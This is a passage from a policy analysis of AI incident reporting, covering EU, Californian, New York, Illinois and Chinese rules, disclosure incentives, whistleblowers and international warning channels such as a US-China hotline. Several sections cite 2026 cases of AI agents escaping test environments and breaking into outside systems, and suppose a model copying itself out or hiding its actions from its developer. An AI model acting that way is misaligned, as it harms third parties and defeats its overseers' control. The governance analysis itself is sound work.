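Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU and Californian laws for requiring notification only after someone confirms harm. This is largely true of California's law, where three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody as far as anyone knows, so they could have qualified only under the deception clause. The criticism also applies to three of the four outcomes in the EU Act. The fourth, a breach of fundamental rights, requires no injury but is hard to apply quickly, because an engineer who finds a strange log entry can't tell whether it amounts to an infringement of Union law. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable proxies for such legal categories before an incident happens.

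The Code of Practice addresses much of the criticism for companies that sign it, since they must report stolen weights without waiting for harm. It covers near misses less well. Companies include them in follow-up reports on a serious incident, so a near miss unconnected to a serious incident has no reporting channel of its own. The authorities may learn of it through an update to the company's safety documents, if the company considers it important enough.

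A reporting duty can rest on possible harm, as it does elsewhere in EU law. NIS2, the directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy and health, covers an incident that has caused *or could cause* severe disruption or financial loss. Thousands of organisations already have to judge whether an incident could cause such harm. It would be odd to require this of a power company but not of a frontier model developer, which knows more about its product than anyone else does.

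Another criticism is that the laws assess each incident separately. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly wrong dosage advice to 3,000 people in twelve countries, and each of them is ill for a day. No single case would be serious, and the AI Act has no rule for adding them up. SB 53 refers to harm from "a single incident". Signatories to the Code are asked to report a pattern only if it relates to an incident already serious enough to report.

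The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers a model. It requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer failures. A failure is major if it affects a critical service and crosses set thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, or losses above €100,000. Firms must also add together failures with the same root cause over a rolling six months, so ten short outages caused by one piece of faulty software can count as a single major incident.

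The fourth of the eight criteria adapts this to AI with three time windows. Incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset, count together if they fall within about 30 days. The window is about 60 days for incidents in similar settings, such as companion chatbots from different companies, and about 90 days for incidents in which different models show the same behaviour. The longer windows allow more time to notice a pattern across companies.

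Even a 90-day window looks short given the incidents of 2026. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August, by which time all three windows would have closed if they ran from the date of the event, so they would have to run from the date of discovery. A bank can also apply DORA's rule by itself, because all the failures are its own. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other people's systems between January and July, which looks very much like the same behaviour in different models, but no company could have seen that from its own logs. Only a central body that received all the reports could have seen it, and it would have needed reports of incidents that were individually too small for reporting to be compulsory.

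Some harms occur continuously, with no clear starting date. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give the examples of sexual deepfakes made without consent and psychological harm from chatbots. They suggest setting a baseline for each harm and escalating when its rate or size changes by more than an agreed amount, much as epidemiologists do for seasonal flu. For AI, someone would first have to measure the normal level of each harm and then justify calling any level acceptable.

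### The case for narrow rules

Whatever their actual motives, the legislators who added the injury condition had respectable reasons to want a narrow rule. A company that fails to report may face penalties, so it needs to know on the day of an incident whether the law applies. Two lawyers can more easily agree on whether an incident meets a threshold of "more than 50 people" than on whether it is "serious." Gomez and colleagues themselves acknowledge that escalating doubtful cases can cause needless alarm and reduce confidence in the process.

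Overload is the more worrying objection, and the health figures show how quickly it could grow. The flowchart produced only two false alarms for each true one in Edelstein's sample because about one event in four was a real international concern. If only one event in 100 were a real concern, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the ratio would be much worse. Out of 10,000 events, the flowchart would catch about 96 of the 100 real ones and also flag about 6,140 of the other 9,900, or 64 false alarms for every true one. Automated filters at AI companies flag suspicious activity constantly, so applying a broad set of questions to everything they flag could easily produce a ratio this bad or worse.

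A rule can cover only a few types of event and still apply before anyone is hurt. Theft of a frontier model's weights is rare and fairly easy to recognise, so requiring companies to report every case would give them legal certainty and add little work for the people who read the reports. The same seems true of agents that break into outside systems. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 test runs, found three such cases and missed one, so an automatic trigger would have produced only a handful of reports.

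The overload argument is much stronger against broad categories such as manipulation or psychological harm, where almost any conversation might qualify. Periodic statistics suit these categories better, with escalation when the numbers change. The best arrangement is probably automatic notification for a short list of incidents, covering theft, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, and a slower process that reports everything else in aggregate.

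### A theft of model weights under each rule

Suppose a developer's security staff discover that somebody copied the complete weights of its most capable model ten days earlier. The copy went to a server in another country and has since disappeared. There is no sign that anyone has used it.

Under a version of the health questions adapted for AI, a cautious official would answer no on serious impact, because nobody has suffered any. But the theft is certainly unusual, and the risk of international spread is significant because the copy has already crossed one border and is very easy to copy again. Those two yes answers are enough to require notification. The official might add a third yes if other governments seemed likely to restrict the company's products.

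The eight criteria give the same result, but the first one creates a problem. It asks whether an AI system was part of the causal chain, and in this case human thieves did everything and the model played no active part. Read literally, the flowchart excludes the theft before the assessor reaches the trigger that explicitly covers it. Gomez's team plainly doesn't intend this. The simplest fix is to check the automatic list before asking about causation, as health officials do with smallpox. The theft would then be escalated at once, provided that the model would significantly increase the risk of misuse. For a less capable model, the assessor would continue through the questions about harm, find no harm, and probably finish with an alert.

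| Rule | Must the developer or state report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions, adapted | Yes | The theft is unusual and the copy can spread |
| Eight criteria | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Weight theft is an immediate trigger |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Probably not | None of the four outcomes has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer has signed | Weight theft is a listed cybersecurity breach |
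| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody has died or been injured |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if there is evidence of greater risk | The definition did not require a victim |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Probably not | The amendments moved it towards California's approach |

A lawyer might argue that the EU Act covers the theft as serious harm to the developer's own property. That would be a strange basis for a warning, because the danger is to other people.

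If the model instead copied itself out, the causation question is easy to answer. California's clause on deception might also apply if the model hid what it was doing from its developer. California's duty to report might depend on whether a person stole the model or the model copied itself out, even though the danger to the public could be much the same.

They change again if, four months later, criminals use the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers in Brazil and a patient dies. The theft now meets California's definition because it has resulted in a death. But the developer can report it only if it learns of the attack and recognises that its model was used, and it has no logs from the criminals' own machines, where the model is running.

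## From the developer to its national authority

International notification rules bind states and leave companies to national law. A treaty could oblige the American government to warn other countries about a stolen model, but the government can't do so if nobody has told it about the theft. In health, national laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases, and without those reports the national focal point would have little to send. Legislators are still writing equivalent laws for frontier AI. They have to decide who must report, to which office and how soon, what the penalty is for failing to report, and whether the office may tell other countries.

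### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

The EU's AI Act contains two easily confused reporting duties. The one in Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

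The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) gives the shortest as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A shorter deadline for a theft of weights than for a death makes sense if fast reporting is meant to stop something that is still spreading. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

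Article 73 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a category defined by use, such as hiring or running a power grid. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, if a grid-control system built on a frontier model fails, the Act may require a report from the model's developer but not from the company that built the system.

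In the United States, individual states impose the duty to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

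New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses imminent danger.

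China has a much shorter deadline, but for a different kind of event. Its general rule on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, gives ordinary network operators four hours to report a serious one. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI, which cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, are only recommendations. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

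| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Telling other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
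| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 2 to 15 days | Set by member states | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | No duty; the law lists only state and federal recipients |
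| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million | No duty; the law lists only state and federal recipients |
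| China, cybersecurity incident rule (in force) | Network operators | Provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours for serious incidents | Set by general cybersecurity law | No duty |

None of these rules requires an authority to tell another country anything. In California, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. The law does not mention foreign governments, though it does apply to foreign companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the California, New York and Illinois laws effectively cover every major frontier developer in the world because people in those states can use nearly every major model. A developer in Paris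 could therefore have to report deaths in Brazil to California, but California's law would not require it to notify Brazil.

The moment at which the deadline starts to run matters as much as its length. California counts from the discovery of an incident, so a company can argue that it had discovered nothing until its investigation was complete. In the text on the New York State Senate's website, the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. In the Medicare case, where OpenAI took from 11 August to 10 September 2026 to tell Australia, 72 hours from reasonable belief would have expired on about 14 August, and 15 days from discovery on 26 August at the earliest. (Both dates assume that the breach counted as a critical safety incident, which it probably didn't,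 because it injured nobody.)

The American penalties are small. California's lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while debating the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined, so the fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

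### Ortega's national security case

All these laws define an incident in general terms, and the developer must decide under pressure whether an event fits. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies do most of this assessment before releasing a model.

Each developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The argument starts from a broad claim, for instance that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support the broad one, for instance that the model can't help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. Evidence supports each narrower claim, such as an experiment that compares how well novices find flaws with and without the model.

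An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help an amateur to intercept communications at critical infrastructure, then discovers that the model is coaching a customer through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim was wrong, so the developer has to report the incident, even if the attack never takes place. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead" to harm. An engineer may not know whether a planned attack could plausibly endanger national security, but can look up what the company claimed.

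The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a telephone line or mailbox monitored around the clock. The notice describes what happened, the effects so far and what the company has done. Ortega bases the deadline on the rules for other dangerous industries in the United States. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, and airlines must report accidents immediately.

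He also borrows the nuclear industry's principle that a weakened safeguard is reportable by itself. In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut plant reported that a secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested an imminent meltdown.

After the notice, the agency coordinates containment. It can later investigate the cause, with access to the model and the relevant logs, and order every developer concerned to fix the weakness. In Ortega's example, a developer finds that a criminal has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. The developer telephones the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the operator. Twenty days after the report, investigators begin work that traces the failure to a new way of getting past the model's filter. The agency then requires all developers to test their models against similar tricks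 before release.

Ortega's definition would have fit OpenAI's runaway agents well. If the company had claimed that its test environment kept agents off the internet, that claim had failed by 26 May 2026, and a notice would have been due the next day. But Ortega's regime applies only to models the public can already use, while most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened in companies' own tests. He says developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and after the events of 2026 that extension seems essential.

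The proposal gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since an event can't weaken a claim they never made. Ortega responds that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would catch most serious misuse, but it brings back the vagueness he set out to remove. He leaves open how much evidence it should take to weaken such a claim, so it's unclear whether one successful phishing email would be enough.

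The agency could also receive too many reports. A company might claim that users can't get past its model's safeguards by prompting it. Users constantly try and sometimes succeed, and each success weakens the claim and could require a report. The agency would need to set a minimum level of seriousness for reports, and its staff would then face many of the judgements that Ortega hoped to settle in advance.

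### Why a company may stay silent

In December 2025, 36 experts from government, industry and research met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises their discussion. The participants thought that companies have too little reason to disclose incidents because disclosure damages their reputation, exposes them to legal liability and attracts attention from regulators.

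A report can give a victim's lawyers the date of the failure and the name of the faulty system. The Code of Practice tries to reduce developers' fear of liability with the principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it may still be damaging. News of an incident can also lower a company's share price or disrupt a funding round. Rivals may learn how an unreleased model works, or win over the developer's customers while staying quiet about their own incidents.

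Current and former OpenAI employees warned in a June 2024 open letter that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. The California State Assembly quoted the letter in its analysis of an earlier bill.

Honest companies also have a reason to wait, because in the first hours their staff may not know whether an odd log entry is an intrusion, a bug or a test. California and Illinois sensibly require the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description (California also asks whether it involved internal use of the model), and they let the company file an amended report when it learns more.

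A simple model shows how large a fine has to be to outweigh these pressures. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that an incident costs the company *C* once it becomes known, in lawsuits, lost customers and everything else. If the company conceals the incident, somebody discovers it with probability *p*. The company then pays *C* anyway, plus a fine *F* for the concealment. The expected cost of silence is *p*(*C* + *F*), so reporting pays when

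*p*(*C* + *F*) > *C*.

With *C* = 100 and *p* = 0.2, the fine must exceed 400, which is four times the cost of the incident. Suppose the law protects companies that report, which cuts the cost of reporting to 40, while a company caught concealing still loses the full 100. Reporting then has the lower expected cost when 0.2(100 + *F*) > 40, so a fine above 100 is enough.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Fine must exceed |
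|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 100 | 0.2 | 400 |
| Legal protection for companies that report | 40 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Better detection | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Legal protection and better detection | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |

Better detection reduces the necessary fine here as much as legal protection does, and the two together make a fine unnecessary. But the protection has to be limited to companies that report. If a law reduced the cost to 40 for every company, including those that concealed an incident, the fine would have to exceed 160 instead of 100.

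The real penalties look weak by this measure. At a 20% chance of discovery and with no legal protection, California's $1 million maximum makes reporting worthwhile only if disclosure costs less than $250,000, and a large company could spend that on lawyers alone. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can demand for a repeat violation raises that threshold to $750,000. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a $600 million fine, which raises it to $150 million.

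The model assumes that the company weighs only its expected gains and losses, which is unfair to many of the people who work there. It also ignores the extra damage that a cover-up usually does when it comes to light, so the fines needed in practice may be lower. More seriously, it ignores the company's ability to choose how hard to look. A company that never searches its logs finds nothing to report, and a higher fine for silence makes not searching more attractive. Anthropic found its break-ins because it went back through its old test runs, which a less conscientious company could have left unexamined.

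California partly addresses this by requiring each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same $1 million penalty. This indirectly requires developers to look for incidents, although each company decides how thoroughly.

### Reporting without blame

Aviation is the usual model for making incidents less risky to report. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation, so it is not the investigators' job to apportion blame or liability.

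For lesser events, the United States has a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA, which removes the pilot's name before adding the report to a database that anyone can search. If the pilot files within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for the mistake, unless it was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. The regulator pays for the system, but pilots report to NASA, which can't take away their licences.

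An AI version would need a similar division of labour. Ortega notes that in American aviation the accident investigators have no regulatory powers, and a separate agency writes the new rules. His own proposal lets a single agency both investigate and give orders, which could make engineers much less candid. National AI safety institutes might fill the role that NASA plays. The Future Society observes that they have technical expertise and fairly friendly relations with developers, and that enforcement powers would undermine those relations.

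However, NASA's system protects individuals, while most proposals for AI would protect companies. A pilot gains nothing from mishearing an instruction, but a developer may save money and time by leaving a test environment badly secured, and broad immunity would give it less reason to be careful. It seems better to protect only the report. A government could promise not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company, but still punish recklessness that it proves by other means. Victims should keep their right to sue, even though this leaves companies with some reason to stay silent.

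Companies also hesitate to tell each other about incidents because competition law restricts what rivals may discuss. The London participants suggested an exemption for safety information, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The exemption would have to be narrow, because regular meetings between the leading AI companies are the kind of contact that competition law is meant to regulate.

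### Whistleblowers

In the model, anything that raises the chance of discovery reduces the fine a government needs. An employee willing to talk can raise that chance considerably.

California prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The Illinois act has similar protections without this rule on proof, but it leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place.

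The California protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something strange must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The protection therefore excludes people such as the staff of Irregular, the contractor in Anthropic's breaches, who were as well placed as anyone to notice the open internet connection.

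Protected employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign government. If an OpenAI employee had called Services Australia in August 2026 to report the Medicare breach, this part of the law would not have protected the call.

Companies object that a mistaken or resentful employee could expose trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw. This risk is a good reason to give whistleblowers a secure official channel instead of sending them to the press. The channel could still include foreign authorities, provided they can keep information confidential.

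### Cloud providers and victims

A government can also raise the chance of discovering an incident by requiring reports from other organisations that see part of it. Many developers, for example, rent computers from cloud companies. A complete set of model weights is a very large file, so the cloud company may notice it leaving. It may also see an agent's traffic going to addresses unrelated to a test.

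The EU's NIS2 directive already covers cloud providers and many potential victims. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An AI law could add a question to the existing form about whether an AI system seems to have been involved.

Incomplete reports from two companies can be more useful together than one good report. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, while OpenAI had already received an alarm about its own agents. An office with both facts could have called OpenAI on the day of Hugging Face's report, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself.

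Current American law is poorly designed for reports from companies whose systems an AI agent has attacked. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from members of the public, a category that seems to include such companies. Illinois has the same rule.

Reporting duties on cloud providers also have problems. Providers promise customers confidentiality and often can't see inside customers' computations, so a strict duty could push them to monitor everyone who rents a server. The Future Society notes that contracts usually prevent the companies in an AI supply chain from seeing each other's data, and a reporting duty would have to override those terms. Some large cloud companies have also invested in the developers they host, and Google develops frontier models itself, so they are not fully independent sources.

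Victims have fewer conflicts of interest than developers, but in 2026 most noticed nothing. Those that do notice an intrusion may not be able to tell whether the attacker was an AI agent or a human. Their reports are a useful supplement, especially when a developer stays silent, but the notification regime can't rely mainly on them.

### A short list of reporters

Few companies train frontier models, so they are much easier to supervise than airlines or hospitals. Illinois will publish a list of its large frontier developers, and each must give the state three contacts. An official who hears of a dangerous flaw could call every company on the list in an afternoon. The official would also come to know how each company tests its models and how often it reports, and so would notice if one never reported anything.

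The same small number makes anonymity nearly impossible. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but if a regulator announced that an unnamed developer's agent had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into a health agency, specialists would probably identify the company within hours. California will have to publish anonymised, aggregate information about incidents every year from January 2027. If that information covers only two or three incidents, removing the companies' names will do very little to hide their identities.

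A promise of anonymity would therefore mislead companies. Governments can more honestly promise confidentiality by restricting who can read a report and how they can use it. California and Illinois have made a start by exempting incident reports from their public records laws. Whistleblowers face the same problem within a company, where perhaps a dozen people work on a particular test and their managers know all of them.

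## From one government to the others: international channels

A national authority that learns of a serious AI incident has to decide which foreign governments to notify and how. Health and nuclear officials already have treaties that specify both.

### How health and nuclear officials warn other countries

Each state bound by the International Health Regulations runs a national focal point, usually an office in its health ministry or public health institute. When national officials learn of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess it. If it qualifies, the focal point has another 24 hours to tell the WHO, so a government can take three days and still follow the rules. It must then keep sending what it learns, such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

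The WHO first gives other focal points, in confidence, the information they need to protect their own populations. It makes the information public only in certain circumstances, such as when it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. This gives the reporting state a little time before the press in neighbouring countries learns of the outbreak.

States must also report evidence of dangers in other countries. If a traveller lands in Toronto with an unfamiliar fever, Canada must tell the WHO within 24 hours, even if the country where the traveller fell ill has reported nothing.

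The nuclear notification rules were a response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries of an accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday morning a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor. Swedish scientists worked out from the wind that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, and Swedish diplomats asked the Soviet government, which at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident at nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

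Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and endanger people in another state. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that the release may reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. It must also notify the IAEA itself. The notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and the place. The state then sends, as far as it has them:

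- the facility involved and the known or assumed cause;
- the amount and type of material released, and how the release will probably develop;
- the weather, which determines where the material goes;
- radiation measurements;
- the steps it has taken or plans to take to protect people nearby.

The duty covers any reactor, wherever it is, but not nuclear weapons. States *may* report accidents with weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they intend to. An AI treaty would almost certainly need a similar exception for military systems, but it would be harder to define because armed forces and ordinary customers may use the same model. One solution would be to exempt a military system from reporting until it affects civilians abroad. The government would then have to report the effects, but not the system's purpose.

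The convention still depends on the responsible state admitting that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air. No government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The doses in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to report.

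Radiation from a nuclear accident reaches detectors in other countries. Australia had no similar way to detect the agent in its Medicare portal, so a government would have a better chance of hiding an AI incident than a nuclear one.

The two treaties also differ in how warnings are sent. Under the health treaty, notices go to a central body, which decides who else needs them. The nuclear convention lets a state warn its neighbours directly, which is quicker but requires the state to know who is in danger. After a reactor accident, a state can estimate this from the wind direction, but the developer of an AI agent may not know which systems the agent has reached. A central body therefore seems the better model for AI incidents.

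### Which state should notify

An AI incident can start in several countries at once, whereas an outbreak or a reactor accident usually starts in one place. Suppose a Canadian company tests an agent on computers it rents in Norway. The agent gets onto the internet and into the computers that schedule the cranes at San Antonio, a port in Chile. The cranes stop and ships begin to queue.

Chile knows that somebody has attacked the port, and it has the address of a Norwegian server. Norway can order the data centre to disconnect the server, but doesn't know that anything is wrong. Canada can make the company stop the test and hand over its logs, but the company may not have noticed the escape.

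The existing treaties would not settle which state must notify the others. The health rules require a state to report events within its territory, which could mean Norway, where the agent is running, or Chile, where the cranes have stopped. The nuclear convention covers the activities of companies under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which could mean Canada or Norway.

The main duty to report should probably fall on the developer's home state, which here is Canada. Only the company can say with any confidence what the agent is, whether it has stopped and where else it has been, and Canada has the most power to make the company answer. Norway and Chile should also have to report what they know, without waiting to find out whether Canada has reported. Three messages about one incident are a small nuisance. But if all three governments had the same duty, each might assume that another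 was dealing with it, so the treaty should make one primarily responsible.

With these rules, the warning can get through even if the company has noticed nothing. Chile reports the attack and the Norwegian address to the receiving body, the office that collects AI notices for all member states. The receiving body calls Norway's focal point. Norway asks the data centre who is renting the server, has the server disconnected and gives the company's name to Canada. Officials might manage this within a day. If only the developer's state had to report, Chile would have to wait for the company to discover its own mistake, which often took months in 2026.

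The home-state rule works badly for stolen models and for models whose weights the developer has published, because the developer can't see what other people do with them. The state where the model is running would have to take the lead, or the victim's state if nobody knows where the model is running. A company might also move its head office to a country with a lenient government. Wording like the nuclear convention's "jurisdiction or control" would help, because it would still cover a company that moved its headquarters but kept its engineers in place.

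The rule would also make the United States and China the source of most notices, because most frontier developers are based there. In the Medicare case, the United States would have had to warn Australia. If 150 states signed a treaty but the United States and China did not, it would produce few warnings about frontier models.

### Four ways to carry a warning

In the state-to-state channel, the developer tells its government, which tells other governments, usually through an international body. A government that sends an official notice has to stand by it, and can order the developer to provide more information. But each office that handles the report adds a delay. New York's law will give a developer 72 hours to report. Even if New York then passed the report to the federal government at once, a foreign government could hear six days after the developer first had reason to believe that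 something was wrong, if the federal government took the three days that the health rules allow. A government may also hold back embarrassing news, as the Soviet government did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

A company could report directly to an international body, avoiding the delays of going through a national authority. Ship captains have done something similar since 1992, reporting pirate attacks directly to a centre in Kuala Lumpur run by the International Maritime Bureau, a business organisation. The centre alerts the nearest coastguard and warns other ships. But captains have every reason to report attacks, because they are the victims. An AI developer would be reporting damage that its own system had caused, to a body that could not fine it for failing to report. Treaties bind states, so each government would have to write the reporting duty into its own law. Some would refuse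 to let their companies send sensitive details abroad before officials had read them.

Most countries have a computer emergency response team, a group of engineers who deal with cyberattacks and often know their foreign counterparts. Hundreds of these teams belong to the worldwide Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). They can exchange technical details within hours because they don't have to draft a diplomatic note. National AI safety institutes formed their own network in 2024, but they set it up to work on testing methods, not to send alerts, and China was not among the ten founding members.

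Politics can interrupt specialist networks too. In 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls. In October 2026, according to CNA, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American developers from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to their models. An institute that can't study a model before release will understand that model less well when something goes wrong.

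The police have a network with a firmer legal basis. Under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, each member keeps a contact point open around the clock. About 80 states have joined, but China and Russia have not. Chile, Norway and Canada are all members, so Chilean police could ask Norway that same Tuesday to preserve the data on the server. But the network exists to help criminal investigations, and the convention defines illegal access as something a person does intentionally. If an agent broke into the port without anyone meaning it to, there may be no crime to investigate.

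A **bilateral line** is an agreement between two governments to call each other. A call between leaders or their close advisers can deliver a warning in minutes, and each side knows exactly who is listening. Other governments don't hear the warning, and either side can refuse to answer.

| Design | Speed | Trust | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State to state | Days | Official and accountable, but a government may hide bad news | All members |
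| Company to international body | Hours, if the company reports | Companies fear exposure and governments fear leaks | Companies whose governments require or allow it |
| Specialist network | Hours | High between engineers, who can't commit their governments | Wide for cyber response teams, narrow for AI institutes |
| Bilateral line | Minutes | Depends on relations between the two governments | Two countries |

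The specialist route looks like the best way to send the first alert, because specialist teams already exist in most countries and the work in the first hours of an incident is mostly technical. The national focal point should receive the same message, so that someone with authority over the developer also has to act on it. A bilateral line is most useful in the rarer case where another government could mistake an AI system's action for an attack.

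### Hotlines and the US-China channel

Washington and Moscow set up the best-known bilateral hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2024, Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises philanthropists, proposed that governments also use hotlines for AI incidents. In one of his scenarios, an American military drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained an AI system that is amassing money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have only minutes to respond together.

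Unlike a home-state rule, a hotline works in the laboratory scenario even when the country with the laboratory says nothing. But hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes their negotiators' proposal just before the leaders met. Under that proposal, each side could use the hotline to warn the other of a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or to explain an action by one of its own autonomous systems that might look like an attack.

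The public commitment is much shorter. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version is almost identical but uses the term AI. Both governments also promised another round of a new dialogue on AI risks and benefits, which the US expected "by" November and China "in" November. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

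The AI talks between the US and China grew out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first round took place within the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Holding the talks there may have made agreement easier, because the negotiators already met often, but it also ties the channel to a relationship that regularly breaks down over tariffs and chips.

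In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models, which fits a home-state rule. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

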